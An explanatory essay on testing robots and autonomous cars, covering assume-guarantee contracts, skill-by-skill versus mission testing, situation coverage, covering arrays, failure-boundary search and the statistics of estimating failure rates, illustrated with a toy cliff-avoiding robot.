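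Contracts also help when the robot changes. Graebener says that one contract refines another if its assumptions are no stronger and its guarantees are no weaker. If an engineer moves the rear wheels closer together and the robot becomes safe up to 60 degrees, the new contract refines the old one. Any mission that could use the old cliff avoidance can then use the new one as far as this contract is concerned, though the engineer still has to check whether the narrower robot tips over on a ramp.

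A is hard to keep true. The navigation could make the robot approach every mapped stairwell at a safe angle, but the robot needs its cliff avoidance most when a cliff isn't on the map or when it has lost track of its position. In those cases, the navigation can't guarantee a safe angle. The robot can't easily check the angle itself either, because a single downward reading shows that there is a drop ahead but not which way the edge runs. Either someone else has to keep A true, perhaps by surveying the building or putting up barriers, or the designers have to build a robot that needs a weaker assumption.

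The assumption also omits the condition of the floor and the robot's speed. A robot that stops perfectly on a dry test rig may slide over the edge of a wet landing. The engineer could add "dry floor" and "no faster than the pole's length allows". But if she forgets a condition that matters, the contract is false, and her calculations about missions will be wrong even though each step is valid.

### Building tests from contracts

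Graebener represents a test with two contracts. The system contract states what the system assumes and guarantees, (A_sys, G_sys). The test objective, (True, G_obj), describes what the tester wants to see, such as a car stopping for a pedestrian, and makes no assumptions. She calculates a contract for the tester from these two:

C_tester = (G_sys, (G_obj ∩ A_sys) ∪ ¬G_sys).

As long as the system meets its guarantees, the tester must keep the system's assumptions true and bring about the situation of interest. A test execution is satisfactory if the desired behaviour appears or if the system breaks its requirements. The tester must avoid failures caused by the test itself.

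Suppose the objective for the toy robot is to meet an edge at 40 degrees while travelling at full speed. The tester may place the edge anywhere that produces this approach, but not where the robot would arrive at 70 degrees, because she couldn't learn from a fall at that angle whether the contract holds. She might learn only that the contract is too weak to be useful.

The same algebra shows when two tests can share a run. In one of Graebener's examples, a simulated car moves along a grid towards a pedestrian crossing. One test requires it to stop for a pedestrian in low visibility, another in high visibility, and a third requires it to brake from its top speed of four cells per step. The high-visibility and braking tests can be combined by having the pedestrian step onto the crossing when the car is at top speed and exactly four cells away, its braking distance. The low-visibility test can't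 be combined with either, because visibility can't be both low and high, and the car may travel at no more than two cells per step in low visibility.

Some combinations are possible but uninformative. In another example, a car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic and a pedestrian crossing. If another car and a pedestrian are in the way at the same time, the tester sees it stop but can't tell whether it would have stopped for either one alone. Writing p₁ for "waits for the car" and p₂ for "waits for the pedestrian", Graebener strengthens the objective to

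eventually (p₁ and not p₂), and eventually (not p₁ and p₂).

The test must therefore include a moment when only the other car makes the car under test wait, and another when only the pedestrian does. This is a good reason not to treat a successful mission as evidence about every behaviour that took part in it. A mission can still be used for the test, because a tester can arrange both moments within one drive, as Graebener does.

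Contracts also let engineers split a test. Graebener imagines two aircraft that must swap places while flying in formation. If engineers have already certified one for the manoeuvre, they can treat its guarantees as assumptions and test the other aircraft alone, feeding its sensors the position of a simulated partner.

These examples are small, and Graebener can write down everything that matters in them. They show that the reasoning works once the contracts exist, but not that engineers can write good contracts for a robot in an ordinary office.

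### Five skills in a row

Suppose a rescue robot has to cross a ramp, climb some stairs, open a door, find a package and pick it up. In separate tests it succeeds at each of these 95 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are independent, its chance of completing the mission is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77.

So a robot that seems very good at every skill fails nearly one mission in four. If it succeeds at each of five skills 80 per cent of the time, the reliability that a NIST pass is typically meant to demonstrate, it completes about 33 per cent of missions. To complete 95 per cent, it would need to succeed at each skill about 99 per cent of the time.

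The five skills probably do not fail independently, but correlation alone can lower the mission completion rate only to a limited extent. If each skill still succeeds on 95 per cent of missions, the robot completes at least 75 per cent of them, when no two skills fail on the same mission, and at most 95 per cent, when all five always fail together.

The more serious problem is that a skill may no longer succeed 95 per cent of the time once it is part of a mission, because it starts from whatever state the previous skill left the robot in. A robot that comes off the ramp at an angle, with a loose track, doesn't begin the stairs as it did in the stair test. If the first skill still succeeds 95 per cent of the time but the other four fall to 80 per cent, the robot completes about 39 per cent of its missions. A skill could also succeed more often within a mission, for example if opening the door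 leaves the arm in a convenient position for picking up the package.

Repeated trials catch some of this. Thirty climbs in a row may loosen a track or heat a motor, which affects later climbs. But these trials don't show how the ramp affects a climb. NIST also addresses interactions by telling engineers to repeat every applicable test after they change a robot's configuration, because adding an arm, for example, can make a robot worse at climbing stairs. In NIST's *Standard Test Methods for Response Robots* (2022), robots also repeat each test alone before they attempt combinations, such as reaching for objects while standing on ramps.

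Contracts can deal with start states more directly, because engineers can put them into the assumptions. When two components work together, their combined contract is

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂).

A pair of components guarantees everything that either component guarantees. The pair can require less from the outside world than the components' combined assumptions suggest, because one component may supply what the other needs.

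Suppose the toy robot's cliff avoidance also guarantees that each swerve adds at most five centimetres to its position error, and the navigation assumes an error of at most 30 centimetres. On the morning round, the robot corrects its position at the lift. If it swerves once each way, swerving adds at most ten centimetres of error, which is within the limit. On a trip with seven swerves between corrections, it could add 35, so the engineer can't approve that trip on the basis of these contracts. She has found a possible interaction failure without running a mission.

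But this works only if the guarantees hold in every run that meets the assumptions, and tests rarely establish that. A skill that succeeds 95 per cent of the time doesn't satisfy a contract that guarantees success. If the engineer understands what causes the failures, as she does with the geometry of the robot's wheels, she can narrow the assumptions until the failures disappear. For failures she can't explain, she has to go back to multiplying probabilities, and estimate each one from the start states that the mission produces. How often real failures arise from such combinations is an empirical question.

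### Who chooses the skills?

Developing the rescue-robot tests was slow and expensive. NIST hosted eight exercises with more than 120 robots at training sites for emergency responders, and spent years on competitions and committee ballots. The tests cover one fairly narrow field, and anyone who wanted equivalent tests for kitchen robots would have to repeat much of the work.

Writing a contract for every skill, with its assumptions (A) and guarantees (G), adds to the work of verification. Contracts save work later, when engineers reuse a skill or replace it with a refined version and can skip some of the retesting. A mission test may well be the better choice for a manufacturer with one robot and one customer.

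The division into skills also depends on human judgement. Someone has to decide that removing a package from a bus requires climbing steps, turning in a narrow aisle, reaching under seats and staying in radio contact. The bomb squads needed 29 test methods to describe such work, and other experts might have chosen different ones. A good division for buses also doesn't help anyone divide up the job of fetching milk. NIST's tests leave out the mission, but it still influences testing, because NIST's developers begin by breaking down mission requirements and buyers select tests with their own missions in mind. Some testers make this link explicit by certifying a robot for particular tasks based on its skills.

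Contracts make this judgement easier to check. If one expert's list omits "keeps track of its position", another engineer can see that nothing supports the navigation's assumption about position. She can also check whether the guarantees together imply that the robot completes the job. Contracts don't determine which skills she should consider in the first place.

Nobody can show that a list of basic skills is complete. NIST accepts that no single test describes a robot's overall capability, and recommends choosing 20 or more tests to represent a mission. It expects a robot that fails those tests to fail in the field, and considers one that passes "much more likely" to succeed. The first prediction is safer than the second, because one missing skill is enough to ruin a mission, and nobody may have thought to test for it.

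For a fully specified mission, contracts can do better. If the guarantees logically imply the mission's requirements, and every assumption is supported, then the list is long enough for that mission. But as Graebener points out about her two aircraft, the method covers only what people have specified. Her contracts cover the commands to swap places and the rule against collisions, but not wake turbulence. An engineer who tested one aircraft with a simulated partner would therefore find every contract satisfied and learn nothing about flying through the real partner's wake.

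## The case for covering situations and failure boundaries

In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, Hawkins and Alexander (2019) argue for basing tests on situations rather than on code or requirements. In their example, nobody who built the car thought about overtaking an over-wide vehicle, such as a lorry carrying a small house, so neither the code nor the requirements cover it. The car could run every line of its code and meet every written requirement in testing, then misjudge the gap the first time it comes up behind such a lorry.

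A tester who begins with missions may not do much better. Alexander and colleagues argue that most of the hard situations a robot meets have little to do with its mission and belong to "getting by" in the world. They imagine a courier robot that crashes through a garden fence because it mistakes the ornament on an ice-cream van for a weapon. Another courier leaves the road to avoid a pile-up and slides towards a crowd of children because it has driven onto snow, which doesn't behave like grass. A tester who writes a representative delivery will think of addresses, traffic and the weight of the load, but will include snow only by chance.

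### What each kind of coverage counts

A tester can measure her coverage of requirements, scenarios or situations, and she could miss the over-wide lorry with any of them.

| Type of coverage | What the tester counts | How she could miss the over-wide lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Written requirements that the tests have checked | Nobody wrote a requirement about it |
| Scenarios | Representative sequences of events that the car has been through | No sequence on the list includes it, or one does in a single, easy form |
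| Situations | Kinds of circumstances the car has been in, such as types of road combined with types of vehicle | The categories include "lorry" but not width |

Hawkins and Alexander define a situation as a starting state plus rules for what happens next. Unlike a scenario, it has no fixed sequence of events. The toy robot's scenario consists of open floor, a cliff ahead, a turn and a second cliff, but the second cliff matters only if the robot turns the way the tester expected. In a situation, the tester puts the robot near a stairwell with someone walking about and lets both react. Alexander and colleagues expect the interesting behaviour to begin once a robot has left the expected course.

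They would judge the outcome against broad safety requirements, such as not touching a person above a certain speed. Engineers derive narrower rules from these, such as that the car must brake within a tenth of a second of detecting an obstacle on a collision course. If a car obeys all the narrower rules and still hits somebody, the rules were wrong. The same test can therefore verify the broad requirement and show that the narrower rules need changing.

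Covering situations can also help testers avoid the programmers' misunderstandings. If both groups misread the specification in the same way, the tests will miss the faults that the misreading produced. Testers who list the kinds of road, weather and vehicle in the world, rather than working directly from the specification, are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistakes, though they may make just as many of their own.

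Alexander and colleagues give a small example of a simulated car at a junction. Each of the four compass directions may or may not have a road, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 junction shapes if at least one road exists. They add four kinds of road user: a car, a bicycle, a heavy goods vehicle and a pedestrian. Requiring the tested car to meet each road user and each junction shape at least once gives 19 items to cover, while requiring every combination of the two gives 60.

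A tester could tick all 60 boxes and still miss a bug in one of them. Suppose the car tries to turn right just as a lorry turns left, and doesn't allow for the lorry's length or the way its back wheels swing out. The boxes require a lorry at that junction but don't specify the directions or the timing, so the near miss might never occur in testing. Alexander and colleagues accept this. They would have the car enter each box several times under varied conditions, and would never rely on situation coverage alone.

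It is also better for the tester to mark a situation as covered only after the car has had to react to it. A map may contain both a lorry and a crossroads without the car ever meeting the lorry at the crossroads. The engineer with the toy robot had the same problem when the robot spent all morning steering round a mapped stairwell and never used its cliff sensor.

### A million combinations, 720 pairs

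Sixty boxes are manageable, but real situations have more than two ingredients. Ten conditions with four possible values each give

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

combinations. At a minute per test, running them all would take almost two years.

Many faults might need only two conditions to coincide, such as a fast approach and a slippery floor. Ten conditions with four values each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, so there are only 45 × 16 = 720 combinations to cover. Each test assigns a value to all ten conditions and so covers 45 combinations, which means at least 16 tests are needed. The minimum is somewhat higher, because with this many conditions some combinations have to repeat.

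A list of tests that includes every such pair is called a covering array. The one below covers four conditions of the toy robot's approach to a cliff, each with two possible values.

| Test | Floor | Speed | Battery | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carpet | Slow | Full | Head-on |
| 2 | Carpet | Fast | Low | Oblique |
| 3 | Boards | Slow | Low | Oblique |
| 4 | Boards | Fast | Full | Oblique |
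| 5 | Boards | Fast | Low | Head-on |

Any two columns after the test number contain all four combinations of their values, so these five tests cover every pair of conditions that all 16 would. But if the robot falls only when it approaches obliquely, at speed, on polished boards and with a low battery, none of the five will reveal the fault.

A tester who worries about such cases can require every combination of values for any three or four conditions, but this takes many tests. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists an array of 3,713 tests that covers every four of ten conditions with six values each. That is about one in 16,000 of the 60,466,176 possible combinations, and running them would take two and a half days at a minute per test. Smaller arrays may exist. NIST notes that, outside one special case, the smallest possible size is generally unknown.

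A covering array guarantees coverage only of the conditions and values the engineer includes. If "oblique" means 45 degrees in every test, she can complete the array without sending the robot nearly parallel to the edge. If she leaves out wet floors, no combination of the other conditions will test them.

### Have we seen every type of situation?

One way to find missing categories is to watch real traffic until no new ones appear. Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, treat this as a version of the coupon collector's problem, which asks how many packets someone has to buy to complete a set of football stickers. Each type of driving scenario, such as a lane change or another car cutting in, is a sticker, and each recorded stretch of driving is a packet.

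Nobody knows how many types there are, so Hauer and colleagues add a hypothetical unseen type with some probability p. They then simulate drawing samples until every type has appeared. When the hypothetical type is much rarer than the others, it largely determines the answer, and a simple formula comes close. The chance of missing it in S independent samples is

(1 − p)^S.

When a new type had a probability of 0.0001 per sample, a simulation of motorway driving with 45 known types needed 46,561 samples to observe every type with 99 per cent probability. The calculated chance of missing the new type in that many samples is just under 1 per cent. A manufacturer that had collected 50,000 samples without finding a new type could then stop looking for types that common. To rule out types ten times rarer, it would need between 459,000 and 513,000 samples, depending on the distribution.

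By the same formula, if one in a hundred of the toy robot's encounters with cliffs is a nearly parallel approach, an engineer would need to watch 459 encounters, or about 19 mornings, to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing one. On a fixed route, she might never see one. Hauer and colleagues similarly warn that driving a car more in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

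Hauer and colleagues also use their numbers more to illustrate the method than to describe traffic. They invented three of their four distributions and adapted the other from a study with just six types. The number of types depends on how similar two stretches of driving must be for an analyst or a clustering program to treat them as the same. They also say that seeing a type once doesn't mean testing it properly.

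### Does more coverage find more faults?

The best evidence on this comes from the group that proposed situation coverage, and it is disappointing for them. Hawkins and Alexander built a simple simulated car that searches a road network for a target while avoiding parked and moving cars. They described each map by three distances, such as how far the car starts from its target, and split each distance into six levels, giving 216 combinations. Then they planted faults in the car's software and compared two ways of finding them.

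Hawkins and Alexander compared two programs that ran tests on random maps. One generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty box. It filled about 170 boxes, or 80 per cent. The other ran every map it generated, for the same amount of computing time, and filled about 78 boxes, or 36 per cent. The researchers repeated the comparison five times, and both programs found all seven planted faults. A map chosen for coverage revealed 5.05 of the faults on average, compared with 4.50 for a map run without selection. In further runs at different levels of coverage, the level explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in how often the tests found faults.

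The experiment was an easy test of the idea, because Hawkins and Alexander had chosen faults that were easy to trigger. They did this because the car was so unreliable that about a third of its runs included an accident even without a planted fault. With coverage, the two faults that affected overtaking did appear in a larger share of runs, by 16 percentage points. However, Hawkins and Alexander think this happened because filling the boxes required longer journeys, on which the car had to overtake more often. If so, a tester could have got the same benefit by choosing longer missions.

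Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, reproduced a test set-up in which a car with a single camera approaches a T-junction and has to brake for another car. The coverage-based test generator favours the weather conditions and junction situations it has used least. An earlier experiment with this set-up had planted fairly gross faults and found random generation slightly better. Proma and Alexander tried subtler faults, expecting coverage-based generation to do better than random generation when faults were harder to find.

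They planted three milder versions of the faults. In one, the software had to be 80 per cent sure that it saw a car before it reacted, instead of the normal 70 per cent. In another, it ignored cars outside the middle 60 per cent of the image. In the third, it braked only for a car within 1.5 metres, instead of 2.5. Coverage still gave no advantage over random generation, which did better overall.

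With the third fault, which shortens the braking distance, the coverage-guided tests recorded 27 failures, fewer than with no planted fault. The fault is unlikely to have made the car safer, so the number of failures may be a poor measure of whether the tests have found the fault. Proma and Alexander suspect that the simple driving software and the single camera caused this odd result. They also used only one junction with one other car, and suggest adding pedestrians, cyclists and other types of road.

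Tests can also be varied without being useful. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) compared six ways of controlling simulated pedestrians beside a straight 99-metre road. He used one to five pedestrians at a time, with five runs of 100 tests for each combination. A test counted as interesting if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision.

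Pedestrians who moved at random tried far more varied actions than the rest, but produced the fewest interesting tests. With one pedestrian, 3.8 per cent of the random tests were interesting, compared with 16.0 per cent when the pedestrian had learned by trial and error to get in the way. With five pedestrians, the figures were 22.8 and 40.2 per cent. The comparison slightly understates the skilled pedestrians' coverage, because each test stopped as soon as it became interesting, which left less time for new situations. Franco-Vivo didn't count whether the car passed, so his results concern the quality of the tests, not the number of faults they find.

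According to Hauer and colleagues, random testing is so hard to beat partly because dividing the possible tests into categories has no general advantage unless the tester has a hypothesis about where the defects lie. Categories based on three distances on a map reflect only a weak hypothesis. A more promising one, which they say applies widely, is that failures cluster at the extremes of each category.

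### Finding the angle at which the robot falls

A tester who adopts this hypothesis looks for the conditions where success turns into failure. She simulates a test, scores how close the system came to failing, and uses the score to choose the next test. For cars, the score is often the time left before a collision. For the toy robot, she could use the gap between the edge and the nearest rear wheel after the robot stops.

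Suppose the engineer first simulates a head-on approach, then approaches at 30 and 45 degrees from head-on. The robot passes all three tests, but the gap shrinks from 26 centimetres to 12.5 and then to 4.2. Recording only whether the robot passed would hide this trend. The engineer expects a larger angle to fail, so she tries 60 degrees, and the robot falls. She then keeps testing halfway between the largest angle that passed and the smallest that failed. The robot only just falls at 52.5 degrees, then stops in time at 48.8, 50.6, 51.6 and 52.0. After nine runs, she knows that the boundary lies between 52.0 and 52.5 degrees.

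With such a simple robot, she can check the answer by geometry. Let s be the distance from the rear axle to the sensor, d the stopping distance, h the distance from the centre line to each rear wheel, and θ the angle from head-on. The gap is

(s − d) cos θ − h sin θ,

which reaches zero when tan θ = (s − d)/h. If s is 40 centimetres, d is 14 and h is 20, the robot starts to fall at about 52.4 degrees.

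She would have learned almost nothing from another success at 20 degrees, because the robot had already passed on either side of it. From the fall, she learns which approaches are dangerous in any building, and that her contract's limit of 45 degrees leaves a margin of about seven degrees. She can also recalculate the boundary when conditions change. On polished boards, where the robot might need 20 centimetres to stop, the boundary would be exactly 45 degrees, leaving no margin. On the original floor, moving each wheel in to 15 centimetres from the centre line would raise the boundary to 60 degrees.

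Halving the interval works because there is one variable and one boundary. For a car, testers may have to search over the speeds, positions and routes of several vehicles. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe a common method, the genetic algorithm. It combines settings from two tests that came close to a crash, in the hope of producing a more dangerous test. It then simulates the new test and repeats the process with the most dangerous tests found so far. When there are too many settings for this, testers can train a neural network to predict which ones will be dangerous. Neither method guarantees that the tester has found the worst case.

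Li and colleagues prefer to calculate roughly where the boundary should be and then test around it. Consider a car waiting to join a main road. It can go safely only if it reaches the merging point before the next car does, so that car must be at least

x = T × v

away, where T is the time the first car needs to reach the merging point and v is the speed limit on the main road. If T is four seconds and v is 15 metres per second, x is 60 metres. The car also needs room to stop behind any vehicle ahead of it after the merge. A tester can then place the approaching car at 55, 60 and 65 metres, and see whether the tested car waits when it should and goes when it can.

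Testing near the boundary also avoids passes that don't distinguish safe from unsafe driving. If the approaching car is far enough away, a reckless driver and a careful one will both get through without changing speed.

### Eight autopilots near the boundary

Li and colleagues applied this approach to eight openly available autopilots in merges, lane changes and two kinds of intersection. All eight had safety failures when switching from waiting to going, often because the autopilot overestimated its ability to get across first. At intersections with yield signs, one autopilot failed in this way in 71.5 per cent of the test cases. The tests concentrated on hard cases, so this figure is not comparable to a crash rate for ordinary driving, but it supports the idea that boundaries are a good place to look for failures.

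The method saves tests by assuming that an autopilot which passes a hard case will also pass easier ones. Five of the eight autopilots violated this assumption: they merged or crossed safely with little room but failed when they had more. In the kinds of scenario where this happened, it affected between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent of the test cases. It happened with all four autopilots that used a neural network from camera to steering, but with only one of the four that had separate modules. Testing only along the boundary would miss these failures, so some tests still need to be spread over the supposedly easy region.

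An autopilot that passes safely through a situation during a manoeuvre may still crash when a test starts there. Li and colleagues restarted the autopilots partway through manoeuvres they had completed. In one case, a car accelerated from 5 metres per second and crossed safely in front of another vehicle, reaching 6.3 metres per second along the way. When the test began at that intermediate point, with the same speed and the other vehicle in the same place, the car accelerated more gently and was hit. A tester would normally have counted that point as covered by the first run.

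None of the eight autopilots accelerated consistently in this sense, and seven didn't brake consistently. One needed 26 metres more to stop from 27.5 metres per second when the test began at that speed than when it had braked to that speed from 30. So a pass under one set of conditions may be valid only for the way the car reached them. A tester could add the car's recent history to the list of conditions, but that would again multiply the number of combinations to test. Li and colleagues would rather have engineers design autopilots that behave consistently, to make them testable, but they doubt that this is possible for autopilots that are neural networks throughout.

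### Arbitrary boxes

An engineer who divides situations into boxes assumes that the system will behave the same way, or at least fail the same way, everywhere inside a box. Alexander and colleagues call this the uniformity hypothesis. If the engineer puts all the toy robot's approaches between 30 and 70 degrees in a box marked "oblique", the hypothesis is false, because the failure boundary runs through the middle of the box. Hawkins and Alexander call their own six levels arbitrary.

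The coverage percentage can therefore change without any change in the car or the tests. Suppose a tester has covered all 60 combinations of junction and road user in dry weather. If a colleague then expands the list to four kinds of weather, including dry, there are 240 combinations and her coverage drops to 25 per cent. Neither percentage measures risk, because the combinations are not weighted by how often they occur.

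Alexander and colleagues reply that the boxes need a theory behind them, which might come from past accidents, a general model of how robots make decisions, or a systematic breakdown of the environment. Testers can also plant faults to see whether the boxes help to find them, though the results so far are not encouraging. Their better reply is that anyone who declares a system adequately tested is claiming to have tested it in an adequate range of situations, whether or not they have written those situations down. A written list at least lets someone else notice that over-wide lorries are missing. This is a good reason to keep the list and use it to check tests chosen in other ways, which Alexander and colleagues think may be its most valuable use, but it isn't a reason to trust 80 per cent coverage more than 60.

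Boundary search makes the boxes less arbitrary because it shows where the behaviour changes. The engineer could split "oblique" into two boxes at 52 degrees, though she would have to move that line for polished boards.

### Failures that could never happen

Some of the crashes that search programs find are ones no driver could have avoided. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of 192 accidents generated by the search tool AV-Fuzzer, in which the other vehicles were to blame for 151. In another experiment, where the other vehicles started at random and kept to a constant speed, they caused all 1,109 accidents. Search tools can also find the same failure repeatedly. One tool reported 52 accidents, which included only four distinct cases.

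Li and colleagues restrict the tests to the car's normal operating conditions to avoid blaming it unfairly. The other vehicles obey the traffic rules and have priority, so the tested car must stay out of their way. The tester also checks beforehand that the car's brakes and engine allow at least one safe response, so any crash is the autopilot's mistake.

Alexander and colleagues argue that estimates of rare events will be at least slightly wrong, so a tester should be cautious about dismissing an avoidable failure as too unlikely to be worth fixing. If the safety target is one in a million, they suggest, she might want an estimate as low as one in a hundred million before she ignores a situation.

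Testing only under normal conditions leaves out hazards that occur on real roads, such as drivers running stop signs. Alexander and colleagues include drunk drivers among the road users they would like to simulate, and the owner of an autonomous car would presumably want it to brake for one, whoever is legally to blame. Throwing the toy robot down the stairs reveals nothing about its cliff avoidance, but it is harder to dismiss a test in which someone bumps into it on a landing and leaves it facing almost parallel to the edge, since this could happen in a building full of people.

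## What tests on one mission show about that mission and about others

Suppose the toy robot has met 998 cliffs on its rounds of an office and avoided every one. A supporter of mission testing would say that the owner can rely on it. A sceptic would ask what those cliffs were like and whether the next owner's will be similar. To judge between them, we need a number that relates test results to behaviour in use.

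Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, define one for self-driving cars, the probability of failure per scenario. This is the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. Write Op(x) for the share of use that scenario x makes up, and let I(x) be 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure per scenario, θ, is then

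θ = the sum, over all scenarios x, of I(x) × Op(x).

If conditions such as speed vary continuously, the sum becomes an integral. The tester decides whether a failure means a crash, a near miss or a person having to take over. Each choice gives a different θ. For the toy robot, a scenario is one encounter with a cliff, and a failure is a wheel going over the edge.

### Why full coverage doesn't give a failure rate

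Testers usually sort scenarios into kinds. If kind i makes up a share Opᵢ of use, and the system fails in a fraction θᵢ of the scenarios of that kind, then

θ = θ₁Op₁ + θ₂Op₂ + … + θₙOpₙ.

Coverage tells the engineer that she has tried every kind. It doesn't tell her the shares, and it tells her very little about the failure rates. Suppose the robot meets three kinds of cliff: wide stairwells, where it fails once in 1,000 encounters; narrow landings, where it fails once in 20; and curved galleries, where it fails three times in ten. If she tests each kind once, she has 100 per cent coverage, and the robot passes all three tests with probability

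0.999 × 0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.66.

About two times in three, she would reach full coverage and see no failures, even though the robot is dangerous in galleries. Even if she knew all three failure rates exactly, she couldn't work out θ without knowing how often the robot meets each kind. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk is unknown even after a tester reaches full coverage on some criterion.

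They think a tester can still use tests by kind to estimate θ if she knows the share of each kind and of the different conditions within it. If she ran all her gallery tests head-on, for example, her estimate for galleries would be wrong wherever robots usually approach them at an angle. Testers who deliberately favour hard cases can correct for this by weighting the results, a method known as importance sampling.

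### What 998 clean encounters establish

The other way to estimate θ is to draw encounters at random from the profile and count the failures. If the encounters are independent and the failure rate stays at θ, the probability of one particular sequence of t encounters with k failures is

θᵏ(1 − θ)ᵗ⁻ᵏ,

which for a clean record is just (1 − θ)ᵗ.

Suppose the engineer wants to claim that the rate is below 0.003. She should ask how easily a worse robot could have produced the same results. A robot with a rate of 0.003 or more would get through t encounters without a failure with probability at most 0.997ᵗ. For 95 per cent confidence, this has to be no more than 0.05, so

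t ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.997 ≈ 997.1.

She therefore needs 998 clean encounters. The number of clean tests needed for 95 per cent confidence is about three divided by the failure rate.

The 95 per cent means that if she applied this method to many robots with failure rates of 0.003 or more, she would wrongly approve at most one in 20. It doesn't mean that this robot has a 95 per cent chance of being good enough. To calculate that chance she needs Bayesian statistics, in which she starts with a view of how likely the various failure rates are and updates it with the test results. This can reduce the number of tests if she has good reasons for optimism, such as the geometry of the wheels, but it can mislead her if she doesn't. Zhao and colleagues describe a conservative version for testers who can justify only part of such a view. The tester writes down that part and draws the most pessimistic conclusion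 consistent with it.

If the engineer plans from the start to accept one failure, she needs 1,580 encounters instead of 998 to support the same claim. If she repairs the fault and carries on, she is no longer testing the same robot, so she can't simply add the new encounters to the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair could do. They see no way to become confident in a repair except by running the software for a long time without a failure.

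The toy robot's encounters are not really independent, so the engineer might do better to count whole mornings instead of encounters. Zhao and colleagues allow the unit to be a trip, a mission or a scenario, as long as the statistical assumptions hold for it. At 24 encounters a morning, the robot takes 42 mornings to reach 998 encounters. If it gets through all 42 without a failure, the engineer can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that it fails on fewer than 7 per cent of mornings. She no longer has to assume anything about how encounters within a morning affect one another, only that the mornings are independent, which is reasonable if somebody recharges the robot and corrects its position every night.

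For rarer failures, the testing time becomes impractical. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a car has fewer than one accident per million hours would take about three million hours without an accident, or 342 years of continuous driving by one car. Littlewood and Strigini discuss a common requirement for civil aircraft of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which would take a thousand times longer to show. The requirement is defensible because, by their account, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

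### The same robot in a school

Now suppose the owner of the office robot also uses the same robot in a school. Its chance of failing at each kind of cliff is the same, but the school has a different proportion of each kind.

| Kind of cliff | Chance of failure | Share in the office | Share in the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide stairwell | 0.001 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Narrow landing | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.25 |
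| Curved gallery | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

In the office, the failure rate per encounter is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.019 × 0.05 + 0.001 × 0.3 ≈ 0.0022.

In the school it is

0.70 × 0.001 + 0.25 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.3 ≈ 0.028,

nearly 13 times as high. With 24 independent encounters a morning, the robot would fall on about one morning in 20 in the office and on about one in two in the school.

The engineer might learn nothing about this from the office test. In 998 encounters there, she can expect to see one curved gallery on average, but the probability that she sees none is 0.999⁹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.37. The robot usually does not fail when it meets a gallery, so the chance that she sees a gallery failure during the whole test is about 26 per cent.

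This robot has about an 11 per cent chance of getting through 998 encounters without a failure. If it does, she will claim a failure rate below 0.003, which is correct for the office, but the school's rate is more than nine times that figure. Sending the robot to a curved gallery just ten times would have given her a 97 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, but she would have had to think of testing it there.

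This is a strong argument for testing each kind of cliff separately, but it doesn't weaken the office test as evidence about the office. The supporter of mission testing was right about the first owner, and the sceptic was right about the second.

Littlewood and Strigini likewise say that an ordinary program's reliability is always its reliability in a particular environment. Operating systems, for example, are much more reliable at some sites than at others. Predicting a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another would require measuring how much "stress" each environment puts on it, and they knew of no way to do that. They also give a reason to be careful about inferring success on easy missions from success on a hard one, because software tends to fail on particular combinations of events that nobody would have picked out, whereas a bridge tends to fail from too much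 of something an engineer can name.

### When a result does carry over

The engineer is not always helpless when the mission changes. Zhao and colleagues do not discuss moving a result from one mission to another, but a simple rule follows from their sum over kinds. Let Opᵢ be the share of kind i on the old mission and Op′ᵢ its share on the new one. If the robot's failure rate within each kind stays the same, its failure rate on the new mission is

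θ′ = θ₁Op′₁ + … + θₙOp′ₙ = θ₁Op₁ × (Op′₁/Op₁) + … + θₙOpₙ × (Op′ₙ/Opₙ).

Let r be the largest of the ratios Op′ᵢ/Opᵢ. Replacing every ratio by r can only make the right-hand side larger, so

θ′ ≤ r × θ.

If no kind of cliff has become more than k times as common, the new failure rate is at most k times the old one.

Suppose the owner opens a second office, where narrow landings make up 3 per cent of encounters and curved galleries 0.2 per cent. Galleries are twice as common as in the first office, and no other type of encounter has increased by a larger factor, so r is 2. An engineer who has shown a rate below 0.003 in the first office can claim a rate below 0.006 in the second, with the same confidence and no further tests, and this might well be good enough.

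For the school, r is 0.05/0.001 = 50, so the rule gives only an upper bound of 50 × 0.003 = 0.15 on the failure rate. This bound is correct but useless, since a robot that falls off three cliffs in 20 would barely last an hour. The engineer can tighten it somewhat because the failure rate at any kind of cliff cannot exceed 1. In the worst case consistent with her claim about the office, the robot fails at every gallery and at about one landing in ten. Its failure rate in the school would then be about 0.076, still 25 times her figure for the office.

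The bound is loose because she is using only the total from the office. She has seen no failures, but she can't rule out that any remaining failures all happen in galleries. To use the rule to claim 0.003 for the school, she would need to show a rate of 0.00006 in the office, which takes almost 50,000 encounters without a failure. Testing in the school itself would take only 998.

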